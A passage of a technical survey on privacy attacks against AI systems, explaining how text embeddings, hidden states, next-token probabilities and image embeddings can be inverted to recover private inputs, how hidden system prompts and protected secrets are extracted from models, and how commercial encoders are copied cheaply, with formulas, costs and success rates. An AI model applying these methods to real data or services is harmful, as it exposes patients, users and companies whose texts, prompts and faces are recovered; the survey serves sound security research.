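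The 47.4 per cent figure is for requests to chatbots, not medical records. Elaasar and Lopes picked the requests from a collection by searching for words such as "symptom" and "patient". Many probably follow a familiar pattern, such as a question about the symptoms of a disease, which leaves less for the attacker to recover from the vector. A clinical note full of abbreviations and numbers would be less predictable.

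These results are compatible with the 92 per cent that Morris and colleagues found for GTR, because their search ran for ten times as many rounds and used a beam, and their test passages came from the same source as the training data. An attacker who made more queries would probably beat the figures in the table, which Elaasar and Lopes do not present as an upper limit.

### What determines success

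Text length has the clearest effect on reconstruction. Morris and colleagues tested their ada-002 inverter on a range of search datasets, and Seputis and colleagues repeated some of the tests. Of these datasets, the inverter was trained only on the web passages in the second row of the table. The scores are BLEU out of 100.

| Texts | Average tokens | Morris and colleagues | Seputis and colleagues |
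|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Web passages (MS MARCO) | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Encyclopedia text for checking climate claims | 73 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 127 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| News articles | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

The two studies' results are close on the first two datasets but differ on the rest. Seputis and colleagues found signs in the original logs that Morris and colleagues had used several versions of the inverter and as few as 90 texts per dataset, which may explain the differences.

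The subject of the texts matters too, though it is hard to tell from the table how much. The texts in the second and third rows are almost the same length, and the familiar web passages scored 15 points higher in the original study but only three points higher in the reproduction. The test by Elaasar and Lopes gives better evidence because it held the number of characters roughly constant. Success under text-embedding-3-small still ranged from 10 to 47 per cent, depending on the kind of text.

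Matching the training texts to the target texts involves more than average length. The inverter that scored only 4.8 per cent on 32-token texts did very well on Quora questions half that long, so short length alone cannot be the problem. Seputis and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. The Quora questions are complete, whereas the 32-token texts were cut from longer passages, presumably often in mid-sentence. An inverter trained mostly on complete passages may generate text beyond the cutoff. If so, the way a system splits documents before embedding them would affect how easily an attacker could invert the vectors.

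None of these studies tested texts longer than 128 tokens. Morris and colleagues note that popular encoders accept thousands of tokens and that people commonly embed longer texts, so the published figures are weak evidence of how much an attacker could recover from the embedding of a whole page.

Training pairs are cheap to produce. Morris and colleagues used about five million per inverter and calculated that OpenAI would have charged $35 in 2023 to embed that many 70-token documents. The computing time for training costs more. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 60 hours on five graphics processors to train the two models for text-embedding-3-small, though an attacker has to do this only once for each encoder.

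The number of queries per text also makes a large difference. For 32-token passages under ada-002, going from 20 rounds of correction to 50 brought no improvement, while adding beam search raised exact matches from 15 to 61 per cent. Seputis and colleagues, who tried many combinations on GTR, found that an attacker with little time should add rounds before widening the beam. An attacker who cannot query the encoder at all may still be able to build or align a surrogate encoder and query that instead.

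### Why a fluent reconstruction can be wrong

An inverter combines two sources of information, the vector and what it has learned about language:

Pr[x | e] ∝ Pr[e | x] × Pr[x]

The first factor is how well the text x fits the vector, and the second is how common such a text is. Suppose Anna's note says she missed a dose of insulin. In similar sentences from the training data, "aspirin" is nine times as common as "insulin", but by the inverter's estimate the vector fits "insulin" five times better than "aspirin". The odds are then nine to five in favour of "aspirin", so the reconstruction is fluent but contains the wrong drug.

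The second factor makes a detail harder to recover the rarer it is, and rare details are often the ones that identify somebody. When Li and colleagues ran GEIA on a question about the population of Fresno, it missed the city's name seven times out of ten, mostly producing questions about "the city" instead. In the hospital notes, vec2text changed the invented surname Arntson to Arpson.

Measures of overall similarity can hide such mistakes. Elaasar and Lopes scored their reconstructions with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts token by token in context. Every prose category scored above 87 out of 100 for every encoder, including those with fewer than one exact match in ten. In one example, the attack turned a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults into one about its symptoms and treatment. They did not measure how many names, numbers or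 other sensitive details their attack recovered.

Fluency isn't evidence of accuracy either. Xiao ran a language model without any embedding, and it wrote fluent text, but only 2 per cent of its tokens were right.

A reconstruction may contain a fact that was not in the input but came from the encoder's training data. Tragoudaras and colleagues took Wikipedia sentences from the encoders' training data, replaced the names with placeholders, and embedded the result. They then tested whether a GEIA model that had never trained on those sentences assigned higher probability to the original names than to invented alternatives. They conclude that an attacker can recover some of the missing information this way.

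Only an attacker who can query the encoder can check a reconstruction by embedding it and comparing the result with the target embedding. If the two match exactly, the text is almost certainly right, because Morris and colleagues found no sign that different texts share a vector in practice. This check makes even a low success rate dangerous. Given 1,000 stolen vectors for passages of about 81 tokens, vec2text would reproduce about 80 passages exactly, and the attacker would know which ones. The check fails if the owner has added noise to the stored vectors or rounded them.

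For the remaining passages, the attacker can tell that the reconstruction contains an error but can't tell which part is wrong. In the painter example, the cosine similarity had already reached 0.99 by the second round, when the birthday and birthplace were both still wrong.

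## Reconstructing inputs from hidden states, output probabilities and image embeddings

The embedding of Anna's note is a single vector, however long the note is. If a doctor pastes the note into a chatbot instead, the language model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer, then a probability for every possible next token, and then an answer. An attacker who sees all the hidden states of one layer can often recover the note word for word, while one who sees only the answer usually gets an approximation or a single fact.

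### Why a hidden state identifies its prompt

Most chatbots run on decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right, so the hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. Some operations in these models lose information. For example, normalisation turns both (1, 2) and (2, 4) into (−1, 1). It might therefore seem likely that two different prompts would end in the same hidden state.

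Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Let r(s; θ) be the hidden state of the last token of prompt s in a model with parameters θ. If the developers draw the starting parameters from a continuous random distribution and train by gradient descent for a finite number of steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability one

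s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. A function with this property is called injective.

The proof uses the squared distance between the two hidden states, D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖². The model's operations are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so D is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters for which the two hidden states differ. Random starting parameters therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where D is zero. A training step cannot map a region with volume into that set, so training does not make the hidden states equal. Because there are only finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs simultaneously.

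Someone could still build a collision deliberately, for example by giving two words the same initial vector. The proof also does not cover models with rounded parameters or non-smooth operations. To test real models, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none. Rounding the parameters to eight or four bits also produced no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found none in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models after rounding the hidden states themselves to eight bits.

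The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. By the same calculation as for text embeddings, a hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, has enough bits for about 3,900 tokens, so some longer prompts must share a vector. Nearly all possible prompts of that length are gibberish, though, so two real documents would not necessarily share one.

Injectivity also does not provide a method for recovering the prompt from the vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard, under which a model is invertible if someone can find a function that inverts it.

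### Recovering a prompt token by token

An attacker who has the model's parameters and one hidden state per token can work from left to right:

1. Run each token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and compare the result with the first observed state. The token that matches is the first token of the prompt.
2. Add each possible second token to the first and compare the results with the second observed state.
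3. Continue until the end of the prompt.

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 20-token prompt takes at most 640,000 trials. Trying whole prompts instead would mean searching about 10⁹⁰ possibilities.

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) uses this attack against outside companies that run open models for users who lack the hardware. A companion paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), gives the details. Two computers rarely produce exactly the same hidden state, because they round intermediate results differently, so the attacker accepts a token if its state is close enough to the observed one. A language model suggests which tokens to try first, so the attacker needs only about 100 tries per position on average. Recovering a 50-token prompt typically takes about two minutes.

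The researchers tested 1,000 web passages, cut to at most 50 tokens, at six depths in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and recovered between 99.7 and 100 per cent of the passages perfectly. In small trials on prompts of more than 200 tokens, nearly all the recoveries were also perfect.

Three proposed privacy schemes shuffle the numbers in each hidden state before sending it to the host. Their designers argued that nobody could search all the possible orders. The attacker avoids that search by sorting the observed vector and each candidate's vector before comparing them. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both become (1, 2, 3) when sorted. Even when the tokens were shuffled as well, the attack recovered 97.6 to 99.9 per cent of prompts perfectly.

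Nikolaou and colleagues developed a version called SIPIT, which uses gradients to choose the next guess, and proved that it recovers the exact prompt. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without error, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from larger models with parameters rounded to four bits. The proof still holds if the observed states contain errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

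In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) attacked much longer prompts by optimising all the tokens at once. From a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, they reconstructed a 4,112-token medical consultation with a token F1 of 87 per cent. That leaves roughly 500 tokens wrong or missing, which could include a drug name or a dose, though they call the result nearly perfect.

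They also tested an attacker without access to the model's parameters, who collected hidden states for other texts and trained an inverter on them. The inverter reached a token F1 of 82 per cent on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) compared three attackers with different resources. The two with more resources recovered over 90 per cent of the prompt, and the third, which had few queries and no other data, typically recovered over half.

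Models also store intermediate results for each token in a key–value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new word. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), earlier research showed that a single layer's cache is enough to recover the prompt.

### One vector per text or one per token

Having one vector per token helps mainly because the attacker can check each token before moving on. With only one vector for the whole text, such as an embedding or the last hidden state of a prompt, a mismatch shows that the guess is wrong but not where, so the attacker can't confirm the first token before guessing the second. According to the theorem, the last state identifies the prompt, but SIPIT needs the states at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone as an open problem.

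An attacker who has only a single hidden state can train an inverter, much as with text embeddings. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) estimates a hidden state of 2,048 numbers from physical measurements of a device, then expands it into 48 vectors from which a language model writes a prompt. The attack aims to recover the original prompt's meaning rather than its exact wording.

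An attacker with a list of possible prompts can identify the right one from a single hidden state. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested this with 500 candidate prompts and a hidden state from a middle layer of Mistral 7B. Under three of the four kinds of noise tested, the closest candidate was the right one 93 to 95 per cent of the time, even when there was enough noise to badly distort the model's predictions.

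### Recovering a prompt from output probabilities

A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model often adds hidden instructions to every conversation. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, tried to recover such prompts from the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token. These probabilities contain nearly as much information as a hidden state, because the model calculates them from its final hidden state h as

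log vᵢ = wᵢ · h − c

Here vᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is a fixed vector for that token, and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With 32,000 tokens and a few thousand numbers in h, an attacker who knows the vectors wᵢ has more than enough equations to solve for h.

Much of the information about earlier words is in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Morris and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts. When the word was far from the end, the probabilities of the likely next tokens could be almost unchanged, but the full list of probabilities still differed. Their inverter therefore worked poorly unless it had nearly all 32,000 probabilities.

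They trained the inverter on about 2.3 million prompts of up to 64 tokens. The table shows its results on new prompts from the same collection, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B as the target. For comparison, they trained another inverter on the model's text answers and tried 20 known ways of asking a model to reveal its instructions.

| Method | What the attacker sees | Exact match | Token F1 |
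|---|---|---|---|
| Probability inverter | All next-token probabilities | 23.4% | 75.8% |
| Text inverter | One answer | 0% | 65.1% |
| Best way of asking | One answer | 0% | 32.9% |

On the version without chat training, the best way of asking for the prompt recovered 37 per cent of prompts exactly, compared with 27 per cent for the probability inverter. Inversion is therefore most useful against models trained not to reveal their instructions. It recovered far fewer prompts exactly on unfamiliar material, with 8 per cent of coding prompts and 7 per cent of conversational ones recovered from the chat model. As with text embeddings, it often got names wrong, for example turning a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into one about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

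Most commercial services don't return the full list of probabilities. But if a service lets users raise the chance of a chosen token, an attacker can work out that token's probability by finding how large a boost makes it the most likely one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 16 bits of precision, this takes about half a million queries for one prompt. Morris and colleagues recommend returning only text and always choosing the most likely token. The service would also have to remove the boost setting, because the attack works even when only the most likely token is visible.

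*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) reconstructs inputs using the probabilities from several steps of an answer instead of just one step. Because the probabilities depend on the much smaller vector h, the method can compress each list without losing information. It recovered inputs exactly 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods, and in one case raised the rate from 17 to 60 per cent.

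Later methods need less access. *DORY* (2024) works from an answer and a limited set of its probabilities, and uses the model's uncertainty to guide the reconstruction. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) needs only text. It reconstructs a user's prompt from a single answer, and a hidden system prompt from several answers to different questions. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to write backwards from the answer, predicting each previous token.

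The text of an answer is often consistent with several prompts. "Bogotá" could answer a question about Colombia's capital or about its largest city. *PTP* defines the task as finding any prompt that could have produced the answer. That may be good enough for copying a company's instructions, but it is less useful to someone trying to learn what Anna's doctor wrote.

### Inferring hidden context from ordinary answers

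An assistant may refuse to reveal a secret in its context, such as a PIN or a diagnosis. The assistants in the *InferPriv* tests left clues in the text that another language model could recognise. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) looked for statistical traces that a reader would not notice.

Suppose the secret is 47 and the attacker asks the assistant for 1,000 random two-digit numbers. An assistant that avoids the secret never produces 47. If the other 99 numbers are equally likely, each has about a 1 in 26,000 chance of never appearing, so the absence of 47 reveals the secret.

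Real models deviate from chance in less obvious ways, so the attacker first practises on the same model with made-up secrets. This provides an estimate of how likely each answer r is, given the question p and a possible secret b. After k answers from the victim's assistant, the attacker chooses the b that maximises

P(r₁ | p₁, b) × … × P(rₖ | pₖ, b)

In April 2026, Fairoze and colleagues tested eight commercial models, telling each to protect a random number. None revealed it in 160 direct requests. The attack inferred the number from answers to harmless requests. It recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four-digit secrets 82 per cent of the time from Opus and 44 per cent from Gemini. For eight-digit secrets, it got at most 41 per cent of the individual digits right, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked nothing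 measurable about secrets of four or more digits.

An attacker can train the attack on all 100 possible two-digit secrets. For four-digit secrets, the researchers trained it on about 900 of the 10,000 possible values, so it must have learned a pattern that applies to new numbers. The percentages are best cases, because the researchers picked the most revealing request and method for each model. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended requests leaked almost nothing.

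The researchers attribute the leak to the model's efforts to avoid the secret. When they put several numbers in the context and told the model to protect one, the attack recovered only that one. With Opus, a longer and more forceful instruction to protect the secret raised the share of digits recovered from 5 to 64 per cent. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more, but this mostly reflects the gap between the two resistant models and the others.

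They also tested whether they could tell from Opus's routine answers that a particular memory about the user, such as a health condition, was in the context. Their classifier detected 64 per cent of the memories that were present but wrongly flagged 32 per cent of those that were absent. If one user in ten had the condition on file, only about 18 per cent of its flags would be correct. This test used a single fictional user's profile, so it is weaker evidence than the results on numbers.

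*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks*, a paper from the ICLR machine-learning conference, describes an attack that uses ordinary questions and a weaker substitute model. The attack succeeded up to 80 per cent of the time against models that handle both images and text, and its success rate rose with the number of questions. With grey-box access, it succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time against these models and text-only ones.

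### Reconstructing images and faces

Researchers were inverting image models before they turned to text. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) started from random pixels and adjusted them until the model produced the target vector. Zhou and colleagues write the general form of this search as minimising

L(φ(x̂), e) + λR(x̂)

where x̂ is the reconstructed image, e is the target vector, and L measures how far φ(x̂) is from e. R penalises images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too much, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

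Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) instead trained a decoder g on pairs of images and vectors to minimise

Σ ‖g(eᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

Once trained, the decoder reconstructs each image in one pass, without a new search. But if several images fit a vector equally well, the decoder minimizes its expected error by outputting their average, which is blurry. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that images were harder to recover from deeper layers. Morris and colleagues contrast this with their finding that prompts were about equally easy to recover from small and large versions of the language model GPT-2.

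Newer attacks add an image generator trained to produce realistic pictures, and they search only among its possible outputs. Zhou and colleagues note that this works best when the generator's images resemble the private ones. The generator also fills in details that the vector does not determine, so a sharp reconstruction can still be wrong.

In face recognition, the stored embedding is called a template. Unlike the 2015 attack on a face classifier, template inversion starts from the template of one photograph, and the person need not have been in the training data.

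A face recognition system accepts a face x̂ if cos(φ(x̂), e), the similarity between its embedding and the stored embedding e, is above a threshold. An attacker with access to the encoder φ can optimise this same score and check that the reconstruction passes before using it. A passing image may not look like the person, because meaningless patterns can also score highly, so impersonating someone and learning what they look like are separate risks. Passing this check with a digital image is easier than matching a different photograph of the person, passing a check that uses another company's encoder, or getting past a camera.

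A leaked face template can't be replaced with an unrelated one, as a password can, because the system has to recognise the same person in different photographs. Suppose the system accepts vectors up to 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5). The attacker's reconstruction gives a vector 20 degrees from the stolen template, and a new photograph gives a template 25 degrees from the old one. The reconstruction's vector is then at most 45 degrees from the new template, so the system still accepts it. Switching to another encoder makes the old vectors useless for direct comparison, but a reconstruction that captured the person's real features may still pass.

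### Comparison by what the attacker sees

The table compares the attacks in this section with vec2text. The tests used different models and text lengths, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

| What the attacker sees | What else the attacker needs | What comes back | How exactly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state per token | The model's parameters | The prompt | 99.7–100% of prompts of up to 50 tokens are perfect | Thomas and colleagues |
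| One hidden state per token | Hidden states for other texts | Most of the prompt | Token F1 of 82% at about 1,000 tokens | Dong and colleagues |
| One noisy hidden state | A list of 500 possible prompts | Which prompt it was | 93–95% correct under most of the noise tested | Bell |
| One text embedding | Training pairs and queries to the encoder | The text or a close version | With ada-002, 61% exact at 32 tokens and 8% at 81 | Vec2text |
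| Next-token probabilities, one step | Similar prompts for training | The prompt or a close version | 23–27% exact | Morris and colleagues |
| Next-token probabilities, several steps | Similar prompts for training | The prompt or a close version | 60% exact in one case | Nazir and Finlayson |
| One text answer | Similar prompts for training | An approximate prompt | 0% exact, token F1 of 65% | Morris and colleagues |
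| Many text answers | Practice on the same model | One protected number | Up to 100% for two digits and 82% for four | Fairoze and colleagues |
| One image or face embedding | The encoder or training pairs | A similar image | Depends on the encoder and the image generator | Zhou and colleagues |

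## How model extraction and embedding inversion support each other

An attacker who wants to recover the text behind a stolen embedding usually needs text–embedding pairs, access to the encoder, or both. The same pairs can train a copy of the encoder, which predicts the embedding from the text, or an inverter, which predicts the text from the embedding.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the known texts and φ̂ the copy. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, trained copies of commercial encoders by minimising

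L_copy = −(1/n) Σ cos(φ(xᵢ), φ̂(xᵢ))

This is lowest when the copy's vector for each text points in the same direction as the original's. For vec2text's first guesses, Morris and colleagues trained a language model to make each known text as probable as possible given its vector, which amounts to minimising

L_inverter = −(1/n) Σ log Pr[xᵢ | φ(xᵢ)]

Both sums run over the same pairs, so the attacker has to collect them only once.

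A copy can then help the inverter in three ways. Vec2text improves its guesses by embedding them, and an attacker whose account the vendor has closed can use the copy to do this. The attacker also has the copy's parameters, so they can run gradient-based searches even if the original offers only black-box access. They can also embed public text with the copy to create approximate text-embedding pairs, expanding a few thousand real pairs into a large training set. How well these methods work depends on how closely the copy matches the original.

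### What it costs to copy an encoder

Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each would cost $35 at OpenAI's 2023 price of $0.10 per million tokens. OpenAI's model pages list the newer *text-embedding-3-small* at $0.02 per million tokens and *text-embedding-3-large* at $0.13, so the same job now costs $7 with the small model and $45.50 with the large one.

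Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, copied encoders using as few as one query for every 40 examples in the original's training data. Tamber and colleagues point out that the attacker in these experiments had full knowledge of the original's architecture and training data, which a real attacker would often lack, and that the copies were tested on an old and fairly easy benchmark.

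Tamber and colleagues attacked two encoders whose designs are secret, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. They paid roughly $88 to OpenAI and $68 to Cohere for vectors of about nine million web passages and search queries, then trained BERT, an open language model from 2018, to reproduce the vectors. Training the larger version of BERT took 268 hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $198, so each copy cost less than $300, including the vectors.

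The table shows how well the larger copies performed on a varied set of search tasks. The scores are out of 100 and are higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results.

| Who embeds what | Cohere | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The original embeds everything | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| The copy embeds the queries, the original embeds the documents | 51.9 | 47.4 |
| The original embeds the queries, the copy embeds the documents | 47.3 | 49.7 |
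| The copy embeds everything | 47.1 | 46.7 |

A competitor who wants a free search engine would care most about the bottom row, where the copies keep about 89 per cent of the originals' scores. The two middle rows matter more for inversion, because they test whether the copy's vectors are compatible with the original's. They are compatible enough for search, but search only requires the right document to be closer to the query than the others are. Inversion may need a closer match, because vec2text's guesses could reach a cosine similarity of 0.99 and still contain factual errors. Tamber and colleagues tested their copies only on search, so their results don't show how well the copies would guide an inverter.

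Cohere's encoder was easier to copy than OpenAI's. With 100,000 training pairs, the smaller version of BERT scored 67.5 as a copy of Cohere's encoder and 59.4 as a copy of OpenAI's, on passages like those it had trained on. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's encoder is based on BERT, partly because Cohere had published a BERT-style tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Cohere had also published its encoder's vectors for large public text collections to help researchers. Anyone can download these texts and vectors for free and use them to train a copy, and they would also work for training an inverter.

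### Fitting a map during the attack

An attacker doesn't need to train a full copy. A cheaper option is to take any public encoder and find a formula that converts its vectors into those of the encoder under attack. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, do this separately for each stolen vector. Their attack writes the text one token at a time:

1. A small language model suggests up to 1,000 next tokens for an unfinished sentence.
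2. The attacker embeds the extended sentences with a public encoder and uses the current map, W, to predict which vectors the attacked encoder would give them.
3. The attacker sends the most promising sentences to the attacked encoder, gets their real vectors and recalculates W from all the vectors collected so far.
4. The attacker scores every candidate by how natural it sounds and how close its vector is to the target, keeps the best ten sentences and repeats the process.

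W is a table of numbers that the attacker multiplies with a vector from the public encoder. Let aᵢ be the public encoder's vector for sentence xᵢ. The attacker chooses W by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ ‖aᵢW − φ(xᵢ)‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large entries in W, and λ, which Kim and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly. If A is the matrix with rows aᵢ, V is the matrix with rows φ(xᵢ) and I is the identity matrix, the solution is

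W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀV

Suppose each encoder returned only one number, and the public encoder gave 2 for a text where the attacked encoder gave 6. Then W would be (2 × 6)/(2² + 0.1), or about 2.93, slightly less than the exact ratio of 3. The penalty makes the fit slightly less accurate here, but the attack could not start without it, because the public encoder returns 768 numbers and the attacker has only 150 real vectors after the first step. Infinitely many maps would fit those 150 vectors perfectly, and the penalty selects the one with the smallest entries.

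Early maps are unreliable, so the attack compares each map's predictions with the real vectors returned. The closer they match, the more weight the attack gives to the vectors and the less it gives to the language model's estimate of how natural the text sounds.

The candidate sentences become more similar to the target, so the map only needs to be accurate for texts like the target. On biomedical abstracts embedded with text-embedding-3-small, the vectors Zero2Text predicted for the true texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 with the real vectors, compared with 0.32 for a map fitted in advance to 1,000 unrelated web texts.

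Kim and colleagues tested the attack on 200 web passages and 200 biomedical abstracts. Against text-embedding-3-large, it scored almost the same on both, with a ROUGE-L of 26 out of 100 on the web passages and 25 on the abstracts. In one example, which used an open encoder, the original text described BACnet as a protocol for building automation and the heating industry. The reconstruction mentioned BACnet and building automation but left out heating and added a claim about how widely people use the protocol.

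Zero2Text beat every rival in the reported comparison, but the rivals were trained on only 1,000 pairs, which came from general web text rather than the collections under attack. Vec2text normally trains on five million pairs. With 1,000, its ROUGE-L on the web passages was about 9, and its correction step made no real difference because the corrector had not learned to use the feedback. The comparison shows that vec2text fails when pairs are scarce and come from the wrong source, but it doesn't show that Zero2Text is the stronger attack for someone who can train vec2text as usual.

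The query budgets were also unequal. The rival methods used the same 1,000 pairs for all the texts, whereas Zero2Text used about 2,180 queries per text, or about 436,000 for a set of 200. These queries are short, totaling about 13,900 tokens per text, so attacking a million text-embedding-3-small vectors would cost only about $280. But the attacker would also have to ask OpenAI to embed more than two billion sentences, which OpenAI might notice.

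### Using leaked pairs without queries

Some attackers have pairs but cannot query the encoder. They may have found a backup that includes the original text of a few documents, for instance, or recognised some public documents in a stolen database. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, need about 1,000 such pairs. Their attacker first trains an inverter for a public encoder on 150,000 ordinary texts, which requires nothing from the victim. The attacker then uses the leaked pairs to fit a map from the victim's vectors to the public encoder's, the opposite direction from Zero2Text:

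W = (VᵀV)⁻¹ VᵀA

This is the same formula without the penalty and with the two encoders swapped. If there are too few pairs to calculate the inverse, the pseudoinverse replaces it. Multiplying a stolen vector by W makes it look like one of the public encoder's vectors, and the inverter turns the result into text.

With 1,000 pairs, the attack reached a ROUGE-L of 41 against both text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-large. The inverter scored only 54 on the public encoder's own vectors, so a perfect map would not have raised the score much further. An attacker who can query the encoder could also buy the pairs. Kim and colleagues counted about 28,000 tokens in 1,000 texts, which text-embedding-3-small would embed for less than a tenth of a cent.

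Chen and colleagues also say that a single leaked pair is enough for a partly successful attack. The ROUGE-L in that case was about 10, while random vectors scored 7. The formula shows why one pair can reveal so little. If v is the victim's vector for the known text and a is the public encoder's, every stolen vector e becomes

eW = ((e · v) / ‖v‖²) a

The fraction is a single number, so all the converted vectors point along the same line and differ only in length. From that length, the attacker can learn only how similar each stolen text is to the known one.

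The pairs in these tests came from the same collection of web text as the targets. When Kim and colleagues used the method on MS MARCO, a different collection of web passages, its ROUGE-L against text-embedding-3-large was only 15. An attacker with 1,000 of the clinic's own notes and their vectors could therefore expect much better results on the remaining notes than one with 1,000 news articles and their vectors.

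Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, also assume leaked pairs and no queries, but they train a surrogate encoder to produce more pairs. The surrogate is a public encoder followed by an adapter, a small added layer that adjusts its output. Training uses three signals besides the usual loss for reconstructing text. One is the squared difference between the surrogate's vectors and the leaked ones. Another compares similarities between documents:

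L_inter = (1/N²) Σ (qᵢⱼ − q̂ᵢⱼ)²

Here qᵢⱼ is the cosine between the victim's vectors for documents i and j, q̂ᵢⱼ is the same cosine under the surrogate, and N is the number of documents in the batch. If the victim's encoder places two notes about insulin close together, the surrogate must too. The third signal comes from a discriminator, a small model trained to distinguish the surrogate's vectors from real ones, while the surrogate is trained to produce vectors that the discriminator misclassifies as real.

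The attacker can then use the surrogate to embed any number of outside texts and train an inverter on the results. Huang and colleagues train the surrogate and the inverter together on the sum of their losses, so errors in the reconstructed text also help to improve the surrogate.

The attack used 8,000 leaked pairs from each of three text collections. Against ada-002, an inverter trained on the leaked pairs alone had a ROUGE-L of 6 to 14, and adding the surrogate raised it to between 13 and 22. On another encoder, most of the gain came from simply adding a surrogate, which raised the score from 12.6 to 17.0. Matching the vectors and their similarities raised it to 19.8, and adding the discriminator lowered it slightly to 19.3.

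These reconstructions are poor, but they may still reveal general facts. In a case study on hospital notes, Huang and colleagues report identifying attributes such as age, sex and disease with 80 to 99 per cent accuracy. Those figures, too, need to be compared with an imputation baseline.

The surrogate also needs more pairs than ALGEN's map does. When Kim and colleagues gave the method 1,000 pairs of unrelated web text, the surrogate's vectors for biomedical abstracts had a cosine similarity of about 0.004 with the real vectors from text-embedding-3-small, so it had learned almost nothing that carried over to the abstracts.

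### Translating vectors without any pairs

The attacker may have only the vectors, without matching texts or any knowledge of which encoder produced them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* presents vec2vec, a method for this case. It assumes that different encoders arrange texts in similar patterns. If notes on insulin lie near notes on diabetes and far from notes on fractures in one encoder's space, they probably do in another's, even though the numbers are entirely different. The attacker embeds a large set of other texts with a known encoder and looks for a translation between the two spaces that makes their patterns line up.

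Let F translate vectors from the unknown encoder's space to the known one, and let G translate them back. Both go through a shared intermediate space. Training combines four losses:

- The adversarial loss comes from discriminators that try to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, both in the shared space and in the final one. F and G improve by fooling them.
- The reconstruction loss is ‖R(u) − u‖², where R takes a vector u into the shared space and straight back to where it came from.
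- The cycle loss is ‖G(F(u)) − u‖², which is small if translating a vector there and back returns the original.
- The preservation loss penalises translations that change how similar the vectors are to one another.

The preservation loss is needed because a wrong translation can fool the discriminators and still have a low cycle loss. Suppose F moved every diabetes note to where the known encoder puts fractures, and every fracture note to where it puts diabetes. The translated vectors could still look genuine as a group, and G could undo the swap, so the cycle loss would stay low. The preservation loss would penalise the swap because it puts the diabetes notes far from the insulin notes.

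In one test, 91 per cent of translated vectors were closest to the correct vector among 8,192 candidates. Removing the preservation loss, the cycle loss or the discriminators in the shared space reduced this share to about zero.

Across the 20 combinations of five text encoders, the vector translated by vec2vec was closer to the correct vector than to any other for 82 to 100 per cent of Wikipedia passages. In six of these combinations, both encoders descend from BERT, and comparing the untranslated vectors directly found the right match at least 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who picks a close relative of the hidden encoder may therefore be able to skip the translation.

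Translating vectors worked less well on hospital records than on Wikipedia. Between unrelated encoders, the translated vector was closest to the correct one for 1 to 60 per cent of records.

The researchers then tried to infer diseases from the translated vectors by matching each vector to the nearest labels in a list of 2,673 disease descriptions, with ten guesses per record. The table shows the range of success rates, and its last column gives the ideal case, in which the vector and the labels come from the same encoder.

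| Encoders | Translated vectors | Untranslated vectors | Ideal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related (6 combinations) | 36–90% | 40–98% | 96–100% |
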